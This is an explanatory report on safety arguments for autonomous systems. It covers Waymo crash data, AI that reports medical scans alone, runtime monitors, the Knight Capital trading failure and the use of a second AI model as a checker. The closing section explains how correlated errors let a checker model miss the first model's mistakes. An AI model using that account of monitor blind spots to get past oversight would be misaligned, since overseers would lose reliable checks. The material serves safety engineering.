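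In the IIHS study, for example, Waymo had three police-reportable crashes involving cyclists, a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval ran from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo's own later and much larger count, 9 cyclist injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65, suggests that the early figure was mostly noise. A hospital whose software treats a rare condition may never collect enough cases to tell whether an early result is noise.

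The most severe harms are often the rarest. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough to make a statistical claim about deaths alone, so it counts them together with serious injuries. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but the two can have different causes. A rare combination of circumstances might cause few injuries overall, with a high share of them fatal. CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argues that proving safety across many environments will take billions of miles in more varied conditions.

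Finally, testers need a correct answer to score each trial against. For a scan, that answer may come from a biopsy, but for many decisions it is another person's opinion. If the experts who supply the answers are wrong 1% of the time, a perfect system would appear to fail in about 300 of 30,000 cases, and a system that had learned to copy the experts' mistakes would appear perfect. Trials scored this way can't show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, however many are run.

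People may disagree about the correct decision on a benefit claim or a worker's suspension even when they know all the facts. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, use the term "specification uncertainty" when developers can't fully define acceptable behaviour, and note that it can arise because the people involved have competing objectives. An agency can still measure how often its software agrees with its caseworkers, but if the caseworkers apply the rules too harshly, a high score means the software does too.

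### Whether to require more than the human average

Even a precise estimate of a system's failure rate doesn't show how low that rate should be. Burton and McDermid point out that ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise in cars without any component fault, gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit. For driverless cars, the usual benchmark is the average human driver.

The argument for this standard is that if driverless cars injure fewer people per mile than the drivers they replace, waiting for a better car leads to avoidable deaths and injuries. Waymo cites modelling by the research organisation RAND, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, a group of American state road-safety offices, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless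 vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' safety record. Pedestrians also face the average risk across all drivers, including drunk ones, because they can't choose who is driving towards them.

Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* presents an objection by analogy with medicine. A company testing a cancer drug can't excuse a death in its trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. Trial participants have also agreed to take part, whereas a pedestrian has not agreed to share the road with a driverless car. Pedestrians never agreed to share it with human drivers either, but a human driver who injures someone can be held to account in familiar ways.

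The people harmed may also be different. Suppose human drivers in a city would injure 100 people a year and driverless cars would injure 18. Because the cars make different mistakes, some of those 18 would not have been hurt by human drivers. The people spared an injury will never know it, but the 18 will know that a driverless car injured them. People who judge safety by the average injury rate can reply that any road improvement has this effect. A new roundabout prevents many crashes and causes a few others, and nobody thinks the people in the new crashes had a right to the old junction.

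That reply is convincing when everyone could expect the change to lower their risk, but much less so when it raises the risk for a group that could have been identified in advance. Diagnostic software, for example, might miss fewer tumours overall but more in women under 40. A reasonable standard would therefore require a system to beat the human average without making any identifiable group worse off. Waymo's figures are encouraging because they show far fewer injury crashes than the benchmark for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists alike. But a breakdown by type of crash can't show whether children, for example, benefit as much as adults.

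The right comparison also depends on what the system would replace. A passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and a sober professional driver learns little from an average crash rate that includes drunk teenage drivers. Waymo says there are no public data good enough to compare its cars with taxis. Teoh and colleagues consider comparisons with average drivers and with careful drivers equally legitimate, and add that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a system "safe".

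Software that outperforms the average radiologist may still not be good enough to work without one, because the hospital's alternative may be to have a radiologist check the software's work.

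## Letting the machine decide some cases alone and sending the rest to people

A hospital can let software report some films alone and send the rest to radiologists. The safety case then depends on the rule that divides the films as well as on the software's accuracy. Software that isn't good enough to replace a radiologist on every film may still be good enough to report some of them.

### How selective delegation works

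The hospital sets up the division in four steps:

1. **Define the scope.** Developers and clinicians state which cases the software may handle, such as chest X-rays of adults. All other cases go to a person.
2. **Score the confidence.** For each case in scope, the software produces a result and a number that indicates how likely the result is to be right.
3. **Set a threshold.** The team uses past cases with known outcomes to find the score above which errors are rare enough.
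4. **Route the case.** Results above the threshold take effect without review. The other cases go to a person, with or without the software's opinion.

Coverage is the share of cases the machine decides alone, and selective error is the error rate among those cases. A stricter threshold normally lowers both.

Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 scans a year and software decides 40,000 of them alone, labelling some normal and others diseased. If the software misses disease in 0.1% of those 40,000 scans, it misses 40 cases. If people would have missed disease in 0.5% of the same scans, they would have missed 200, so letting the software decide prevents 160 missed diagnoses.

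The software and people have to be compared on the same scans, because the software decides only the scans that are easy for it, and these may be easy for people too. People who miss disease in 0.5% of all scans might miss it in only 0.05% of the easy ones. They would then have missed 20 patients, and letting the software decide alone would double that number.

The result also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose 1,000 of the 40,000 scans show disease, which means the software misses 4% of those and people miss 20%. The table shows what happens if the number of scans showing disease doubles and the software still decides 40,000 scans alone.

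| Diseased scans among the 40,000 | Software misses | People miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 (0.1%) | 200 (0.5%) |
| 2,000, of the same kinds as before | 80 (0.2%) | 400 (1%) |
| 2,000, half of them a new kind that the software misses 50% of the time | 540 (1.35%) | 400 (1%) |

In the second row, delegation prevents more missed diagnoses than before, but a safety case stating a selective error of 0.1% is no longer true. In the third row, people would do better than the software.

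Many products decide alone only when they classify a scan as normal. The software has missed any disease in those scans, so a radiologist who read them could only reduce the number of misses. The hospital therefore needs a reason other than fewer misses to leave them unread, for example, that the radiologist would find more disease by spending the time elsewhere.

### Four ways to divide the cases

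Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, compare three earlier designs with their own.

**CoDoC**, from Google and DeepMind, is a small program that works alongside existing diagnostic software without changing it. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that CoDoC learns from the software's score from 0 to 1, the clinician's opinion and the true outcome, for instance from a biopsy, in each past case. It estimates whether the software or the clinician is more likely to be right at each score. It usually accepts the software's result when the score is very low or very high, and defers to the clinician in between.

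*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022) tested CoDoC on past cases. In Britain, two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. Compared with that system, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives, found as many cancers, and reduced human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7.

CoDoC was less successful with chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, where it improved on only three of five commercial products. To check whether any rule based on the confidence score could have helped with the two most accurate products, Dvijotham and colleagues fitted a very flexible rule directly to the test answers. Even that rule gained almost nothing. Sending cases to people helps only if the score can identify the cases on which people do better.

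**Decision referral** uses two thresholds. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) designed it for mammograms in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. If an exam scores below the lower threshold, the software classes it as normal. A radiologist reads all the others without seeing the software's result. If the radiologist calls an exam normal but it scored above the upper threshold, the software shows a warning.

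At two screening sites that had supplied no training data, the software alone was worse than the average radiologist. It found 84.6% of the cancers (sensitivity), against 87.2% for the radiologist, and correctly cleared 91.3% of the healthy women (specificity), against 93.4%. Letting the software decide some exams and sending the rest to the radiologist raised the radiologist's sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0, while the software cleared 63% of the exams.

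Moving the lower threshold changes the balance between workload and accuracy. The table compares each setting with a radiologist working alone, while the upper threshold stays fixed.

| Cancers above the lower threshold in earlier data | Exams the software clears | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73.8% | +1.0 points | +1.8 points |
| 97% | 63.0% | +2.6 points | +1.0 points |
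| 98% | 53.1% | +3.5 points | +0.3 points |
| 99% | 44.5% | +3.8 points | −0.1 points |

Even in the 97% row, the software would clear about 3% of cancers as normal. The warnings more than make up for this loss by catching cancers that a single radiologist overlooked. A hospital that adopted the lower threshold without the warnings would lose the gain in sensitivity.

These results come from a simulation funded by the company that makes the software. It assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification, right or wrong. It also included only cancers that at least one of the two original readers had found, so it can't show how the design handles cancers that both missed. The British test of CoDoC is stronger in this respect, because it counted any cancer that a biopsy confirmed within 39 months.

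In the simplest design, **reporting only confident normals**, the software reports chest X-rays that it confidently classes as normal, and every other film follows the hospital's usual route. Jia and colleagues object that this gives up the software's help on abnormal films, where it might find something a radiologist would miss. They object that CoDoC can let the software decide alone on a serious finding just because the score is high. They consider decision referral the closest to their own design, but say it also ignores facts about the patient that don't appear in the image.

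Jia and colleagues propose **autonomous decision support**, which sends each case to the AI alone, to a clinician alone, or to a clinician who can see the AI's result. The criteria for delegation are the type of task, the clinical context, the stakes of the decision, the AI's confidence, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and people.

Some evidence suggests that a third route helps. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, trained a program to choose among the same three routes, using medical images that human readers had also assessed. It outperformed a program with only two routes, people alone, AI alone, and people who had AI guidance on every case. However, the program learned its rule for choosing a route from data, whereas Jia and colleagues want clinicians and developers to write the rule together.

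### A bowel biopsy goes through the criteria

Jia and colleagues illustrate their criteria with COBIx, a tool that classifies biopsies from the colon and rectum. These biopsies make up about 10% of the tissue samples laboratories receive, and 30% to 40% of these biopsies are normal. COBIx sorts them into five categories. The first is for normal biopsies, and the other four divide abnormal biopsies by whether they show abnormal growth and whether they are urgent.

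| Criterion | How it applies to COBIx |
|---|---|
| Type of task | COBIx handles only slides of colon or rectal tissue from adults, prepared with a standard stain |
| Clinical context | A pathologist reads the slide if the patient has had a transplant or if the endoscopy found something abnormal |
| Importance of the decision | A pathologist reads every slide that COBIx classes as abnormal, however confident the result |
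| AI's confidence | A pathologist reads every slide with a low-confidence result, and can ask to see the result |
| AI's weaknesses | A pathologist reads the slide if a doctor suspects a disease that COBIx is known to miss |
| People's weaknesses | Not used, because pathologists' errors on these slides follow no clear pattern |

Suppose an adult has a biopsy during an endoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The laboratory scans the slide, and a quality check confirms that the image is in focus and shows enough colon tissue. The patient has never had a transplant, so there is no risk of transplant-related graft-versus-host disease, which is so rare that COBIx has not learned to detect it.

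COBIx then classes the slide as normal with high confidence. If the endoscopy was also normal, the laboratory can issue the report without a pathologist. If the doctor saw an abnormal patch, a pathologist reads the slide, because the two findings conflict. The slide and the score are the same in both cases, so the route depends on the endoscopy result, which COBIx doesn't have.

If COBIx had instead found a small area of possible cancer, a pathologist would read the slide with that result displayed, so the software can flag a cancer but can't diagnose it.

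This is a proposed workflow, and two of the paper's authors own shares in the company behind COBIx. Jia and colleagues also warn against assuming that coverage equals time saved, because the slides the software takes over are usually the quickest to read. Suppose a pathologist spends two minutes on a normal slide and eight on an abnormal one. If 35 of every 100 slides are normal and the software reports all of them, the pathologist saves 70 minutes out of 590, so 35% coverage reduces the workload by only 12%.

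### Devices that already work without a clinician

The US Food and Drug Administration authorised a device for autonomous use in April 2018, as The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out, although Jia and colleagues write that regulators have approved none. The device, IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks photographs taken at a primary care clinic for diabetic retinopathy. No clinician interprets the photographs, and the maker accepts liability for the device's diagnostic errors.

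*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) describes the device's main trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites and compared the device's results with those of an independent reading centre that had more detailed images. The device found about 87% of the patients who had more than mild disease, so it missed roughly one in eight who needed a specialist. It correctly cleared about 90% of the others. The argument for using it anyway is that many people with diabetes don't get a yearly eye examination.

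The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* describes programs like ChestLink, Oxipit's software for reporting normal chest X-rays autonomously, as contentious among radiologists. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner and colleagues ran ChestLink on films from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, after radiologists had reported them. ChestLink classified 99.1% of the abnormal films as not safe to clear, and it correctly cleared 120 normal films, only 7.8% of the total.

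ChestLink also cleared 10 abnormal films, one of which showed a critical finding. Its selective error was therefore 10 out of 130, or nearly 8%, despite its high sensitivity. The rate was so high because 72% of the patients had an abnormal film, and it would be much lower at a clinic where most people are healthy. The hospitals' own radiologists had missed far more of the abnormal films, although many of the missed findings were minor.

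DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions for signs of cancer. Studies of DERM mostly compare its classifications with biopsies or dermatologists' diagnoses. In 2025 it received EU certification to make some decisions without a clinician. The same year, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS, recommended it for three years of use while hospitals collect more evidence. One gap in the evidence is its accuracy on black and brown skin.

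### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

In September 2026 the German company Vara received EU certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. The certification covers organised screening of women without symptoms, and at least one radiologist must read each of the remaining exams. National guidelines will determine whether screening programmes use the software. Vara's earlier certificate, from October 2025, covered software that acts as an independent second reader in place of one of two radiologists.

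The main study that Vara cites, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection* (PRAIM), tested AI as support for radiologists, not the new arrangement. It covered 463,094 women in a German programme where two radiologists interpret each mammogram. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, but they chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed. MedTech Dive notes that Vara funded the study.

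A trial in Córdoba, Spain, gives more direct evidence about unread mammograms. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how Elías-Cabot and colleagues assessed 31,301 women's exams in two ways. In the standard method, two radiologists read each exam without AI. In the other, the AI product Transpara gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10 and labelled those scoring 1 to 7 as normal. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

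| | Standard reading | Partly autonomous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that no radiologist read | 0 | 19,917 |
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The partly autonomous arrangement found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, and it missed 24 that standard reading found. Eleven of those 24 were in exams that Transpara had labelled normal, a selective error of about 1 in 1,800. The 54 extra cancers all came from exams that radiologists read with AI support, while leaving the other exams unread saved time.

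Finding those 11 cancers would have taken 39,834 readings, two for each of the 19,917 unread exams, or about 3,600 readings per cancer. Radiologists needed only about 100 readings per cancer for the exams they did read. A screening programme that is short of radiologists could reasonably decide to use their time elsewhere, even though it would miss those 11 cancers.

Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in tomosynthesis exams, which build a layered image of the breast. The miss rate was about 1 cancer per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis exams, compared with 1 per 5,400 unread standard mammograms. The numbers are small, but the difference is a reason to set a separate threshold for each type of exam.

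Reports disagree about whether the recall rate met the trial's standard for being no worse than usual. Allegretto writes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it did. OncoDaily says that it didn't, and the figures support OncoDaily. The trial allowed a relative increase of 5%, but the recall rate rose by 14.8%. About 220 more women had further tests, and the programme found 30 more cancers.

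The trial also couldn't compare the two arrangements on interval cancers, which appear between screenings, because every woman went through both. The 1 in 1,800 figure therefore leaves out any cancer in an unread exam that the standard readers also missed.

Other recent studies leave largely open the question of whether some exams can go unread by a person. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past tomosynthesis exams. The study found that sending only the high-risk exams to a radiologist could cut reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. ecancer reports that in a Swedish randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, the AI sent low-risk exams to one radiologist instead of two, so a person still read every exam.

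A 2026 review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, concludes that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and to reduce workload, but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. The Córdoba trial fits that conclusion, since radiologists still read the third of exams that contained nearly all the known cancers. More trials are under way or about to start. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* trial compares AI combined with radiologists against two radiologists. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the start of recruitment for EDITH, a British trial of AI-assisted screening.

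### When confidence scores are wrong

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the software's actual accuracy, so results scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Jia and colleagues warn that neural networks are often overconfident. If a hospital delegates 40,000 scans to the software because their scores imply one error per 1,000, it expects 40 errors. If the true rate is three per 1,000, there will be 120.

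The hospital can reduce this danger by choosing the threshold based on errors on past cases instead of taking the scores literally. The scores then only have to rank safer cases above riskier ones. Better estimates of uncertainty can also reduce the number of cases sent to people. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added such estimates to a program that detects fluid around the lungs. The program then performed as well as before while sending 36% of patients to a person instead of 69%.

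A threshold that works in one hospital can fail in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system performed well on 115,973 past exams from the NHS, but researchers had to recalibrate the threshold when they connected the system to live data at 12 sites, because the exams were too different. The software's results didn't affect patients' care in the live test. If it had been clearing exams alone, the hospitals would have needed to find the problem before relying on its results.

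CoDoC's developers faced a similar problem when they applied British and American diagnostic software to a new group of American women. The software was less accurate there, but after they retrained the deferral rule on local cases, the software and radiologists together outperformed either alone. Retraining requires the new hospital to first collect cases with known outcomes, which may not include rare diseases.

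Delegation can also change how people handle the remaining cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with software that withheld its uncertain predictions. Withholding them reduced the harm from bad advice, but the clinicians missed more conditions than they did with no AI. They may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The effect appeared only among clinicians new to AI, so training might prevent it.

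The simulations of CoDoC and decision referral could not detect this effect, because they reused opinions that clinicians had formed without AI. Jia and colleagues raise a problem that would take longer to appear. Trainees learn what normal looks like from easy cases, so if the software takes most of those cases, trainees may later see disease where there is none.

### Who decides when a person is needed

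A more basic objection is that the output of the system being supervised determines which cases people review. CoDoC's deferral rule uses only the diagnostic software's score. If the software gives a tumour a score of 0.01, the same mistake produces the wrong result and keeps the film from reaching a radiologist. This common-cause failure is most dangerous when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong result.

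Defenders can answer that people also decide when to ask for help, and may do it worse. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compares two ways of dividing the work on chest X-rays of patients who might have a severe form of lung failure. Diagnoses were correct 86.9% of the time when the AI read first and passed uncertain cases to a physician, and 82.4% of the time when the physician read first and passed uncertain cases to the AI. This suggests that software can decide reasonably well when to refer a case, although the margins of error overlap and the result doesn't show that the AI flagged its worst mistakes as uncertain.

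Another reply is to monitor the software from outside. Vara says its monitoring system, ATMON, checks each site's equipment, daily performance, cancer detection and recall rates, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if they move outside set limits. Such a system can stop a widespread fault, but it is much less useful for catching a single missed cancer.

The strongest reply is that a hospital can write fixed exclusions that apply whatever the model's score is. In the COBIx workflow, a patient with a transplant goes to a pathologist even if the software is 99.9% confident that the slide is normal. The US authorisation for LumineticsCore similarly covers only adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The model's output can't override these rules, because they depend on facts about the patient.

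The endoscopy check goes further, because it can catch errors that nobody predicted. If COBIx confidently calls 10 diseased biopsies normal, but the endoscopist saw something wrong in eight of those patients, a pathologist reads those eight. The check gives little protection against microscopic colitis, an inflammation of the bowel that usually looks normal through an endoscope. The laboratory would need to test COBIx on that disease separately or exclude patients whose symptoms suggest it.

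Each exclusion lowers coverage, and it works only if the laboratory receives the information it depends on. If the request form doesn't mention the patient's transplant, the biopsy stays on the automatic route.

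## Operating limits and automatic checks in place of a reviewer

A rule that sends every transplant patient's biopsy to a pathologist is an operating limit, and a laboratory has hours to apply it. A drone caught in a gust has a fraction of a second to respond, so engineers build the check into the machine. Automatic checks can block plainly dangerous actions, but they are much worse at detecting wrong decisions that look ordinary.

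### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler program that checks a system while it operates. Suppose a neural network steers a delivery drone, and its makers have shown that it flies safely in winds below 15 kilometres an hour. Many times a second, the monitor repeats the same steps:

1. **Check the conditions.** It compares the wind speed, battery charge and position with fixed limits.
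2. **Check the proposed action.** Before the motors respond, it compares the speed and height the network has requested with fixed maximums.
3. **Pass or block the command.** If everything is within limits, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise the monitor blocks it and switches control to a basic program that can only hover, return or land.
4. **Delay the return.** The network regains control only after conditions have stayed within limits for a set time. Without this step, a gusty wind could make the drone switch back and forth.

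Because the monitor has only a few rules, engineers can test it far more thoroughly than the network. They may prove mathematically that the monitor never passes on a command to exceed the maximum speed. Hawkins and colleagues caution that such a proof applies to a model of the system, so engineers also have to show that the model matches the real machine. For example, if the wind sensor reads too low, a correctly programmed monitor will still let the drone fly in a dangerous wind.

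Sensors can be slow or inaccurate, so engineers set operating limits below what the system can handle. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 kilometres an hour has its limit set at 12, which rules out some safe flights. Other limits need a substitute measurement. A car that must not drive itself in very heavy rain can use its wipers switching to rapid as the cutoff, provided they switch before the rain reaches the limit.

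An operating range can also have gaps. Hawkins and colleagues describe tumour-detection software that is valid only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, because of the available training data. A monitor that checked only the minimum and maximum ages would let the software read a 55-year-old's scan.

Monitors work best where the danger is visible in the action itself. A command to fly into a building is wrong regardless of how the network produced it. But "normal" is an ordinary output for X-ray software, whether or not the patient has a tumour. A monitor can reject a blurred film or a child's film, but it can't detect that the software has missed something on a clear film of an adult.

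### Arguing for safety outside the limits

A system can go outside its operating limits before it has time to withdraw, for instance when a flash flood covers the road. SACE, the York method for autonomous systems, therefore requires developers to argue that the system is safe both within its limits and when it leaves them. The argument for the second case depends on three claims.

**The system recognises the boundary of its operating limits.** Hawkins and colleagues imagine a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow. As the temperature drops, rain becomes sleet and then snow, and the robot has no clear point at which to stop. Developers have to examine how the robot behaves as it approaches the boundary, crosses it and comes back, and whether it could react too early, too late or by mistake. Tests can cover only some points on a complicated boundary, so developers may also need simulation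 and analysis.

An automated system needs a strategy for when it is outside its operating limits. A submersible that sinks too deep can rise again, but a car can't stop a storm, so it needs another way to reduce the risk. A drone that the wind has carried out to sea must be able to detect that its usual emergency landing would put it in the water. Satellites that lose contact with the ground have "safe modes", in which they turn their solar panels to the sun, point an antenna at the earth and wait for commands.

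**The system transfers control safely at its operating limits.** A ship that steers itself only in wide channels may have to hand control to the crew and take it back several times on one voyage. It can cause an accident by keeping control in a narrow channel, or by giving up control in a wide one before the crew is ready.

Many developers would like the strategy to be handing over to a person, so a safety case with no reviewer can still depend on a human. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over, during which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels nearly a kilometre. People also have to take over in the most difficult situations, when they may be out of practice.

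### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Road works are a hard test of these claims, because a lane within a car's limits in the afternoon may be closed by the evening. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 and in June filed a recall report describing more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Some had driven past ramp-closure signs, CBS News reports in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo made changes and began gradually resuming freeway trips in late July.

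On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo also recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles over problems with closed lanes and police hand signals.

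The cars' safeguards did not handle closed work zones, although Waymo had known about the problem for months and had already tried to fix it. In SACE's terms, this looks like a failure to recognise the boundary. The cars either did not detect the closure or detected it and responded wrongly, and each fault would need a different repair.

Waymo points out that the incident on Route 101 caused no collision or injury, and its overall crash record is much better than human drivers'. That record couldn't answer the regulator's question, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. The three cars that entered the same closure also ran the same software as thousands of others.

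The state responded with a cruder limit, banning Waymo's cars from freeways. This is much easier to enforce than a rule against entering temporary closures, because a car can identify a freeway from a map alone but needs good perception to recognise a closure. But it also prevents every freeway trip that would have been safe. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

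### Limits on automated trading

In share trading, regulators have written many of the limits into law. A failure at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 is the standard example of what the limits must catch. It cost the firm more than $460 million. According to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, the firm's order router was handling 212 small orders from retail customers when it sent millions of orders to the market over 45 minutes and completed more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

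The router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician forgot to copy new code to one of the servers, and no colleague checked. The old code on that server had once stopped the child orders when the parent order was complete, but Knight had since moved that feature and never retested it. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of stock it did not own, according to SEC findings quoted by Courthouse News.

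A limit on the size of each order would probably have missed the fault, because the trades involved about 397 million shares in total but only about 100 shares each. A limit on the running total would have caught it. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $100 million in about 40 seconds. A simple comparison between orders received and trades made would also have caught it, since there were nearly 19,000 trades for every customer order.

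US law already required such limits. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital thresholds, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. Advisor.ca reports that Knight's own review had mostly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked, when it should have considered how the router might malfunction. A safety case that starts from the available safeguards instead of the hazards can miss hazards in the same way.

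The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out the controls in more detail. Under its chapter on *Resilience of Trading Systems*, before an order reaches the market, firms must apply price collars (which block orders outside a set price range), a maximum value and volume for each order, and a limit on the number of messages. The regulation also requires a "kill functionality" that can cancel all of a firm's unexecuted orders at once. Other controls send alerts during trading and track the firm's risks afterwards.

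If a person must notice a problem and work out which program is responsible before triggering a kill switch, the delay can be expensive, so WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists the need for controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally as one of the lessons of the case. Even an instant halt would not have reversed the trades Knight had already made.

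### A second AI as checker

A fixed limit cannot establish whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, so developers may have a second AI check the first one's decisions. This is cheaper than employing reviewers and almost as fast as a monitor, but it depends on the two systems making different mistakes.

Suppose the first system is wrong in 1% of cases and the checker misses 10% of errors. The table compares a checker whose mistakes are independent of the first system's with one that is certain to miss half of the first system's errors, perhaps because both learned from the same faulty data.

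| Out of 100,000 decisions | Independent checker | Checker with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| First system's errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors the checker is bound to miss | 0 | 500 |
| Other errors it misses (10%) | 100 | 50 |
| Errors that get through | 100 (0.1%) | 550 (0.55%) |

Improving the checker helps little if the blind spot remains. Even if it missed only 1% of the errors outside the blind spot, 505 errors would still get through. A developer who tested the original checker only on errors outside the blind spot would measure a 10% miss rate and put 0.1% in the safety case.

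Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two systems that judge the same claims. If they wrongly accept a share *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, the share that both accept is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Two systems with error rates of 10% and 5% would both accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent, and 5% in the worst case. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the written answers of pairs of language models. If the errors were correlated at that level, both systems would accept about 2.1% of false claims, about four times the figure for independent systems.

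Other studies also find that models' errors overlap substantially. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, covers more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more overlap in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model may repeat a larger share of them.

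Adding more checkers doesn't solve this, because they can make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The panel carried about as much information as two independent voters, and its majority vote was hardly better than the best single model. People also disagree on many of the items, and the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. Shared errors are still a concern for benefit claims and other decisions that involve interpretation.

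Choosing a checker from another company may not help much either. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, their errors became less correlated, but the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed. Using a different type of checker has also had disappointing results. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and specialised decision models tend to make grading errors in the same places.

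The evidence from programming is more encouraging. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-launch program, and their programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every program had to follow.

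Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that decided by majority failed 131 times, and about two-thirds of the groups never failed. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that groups of three AI-written programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent. When the programs came from the same model, the figure fell below 30%. A second AI is thus often worth having, as long as the safety case doesn't multiply the two error rates. The developer should run both systems on cases with known answers and report how often both are wrong.

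When few known answers are available, contradictions can reveal some errors that models share. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error, and the check can detect it without knowing the right answer. The method misses cases where both models give wrong but consistent answers.

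Checking a file against separate information gives better protection than having a second AI read the same file. If a claimant's file lists someone else's wages, two AIs that read it can both wrongly conclude that the claimant earns too much to qualify. A simple program that compares the file with the employer's payroll could catch the error.

### Decisions with no safe fallback

Once a monitor or a checker has detected a problem, the system has to do something else, and some decisions offer no harmless alternative.

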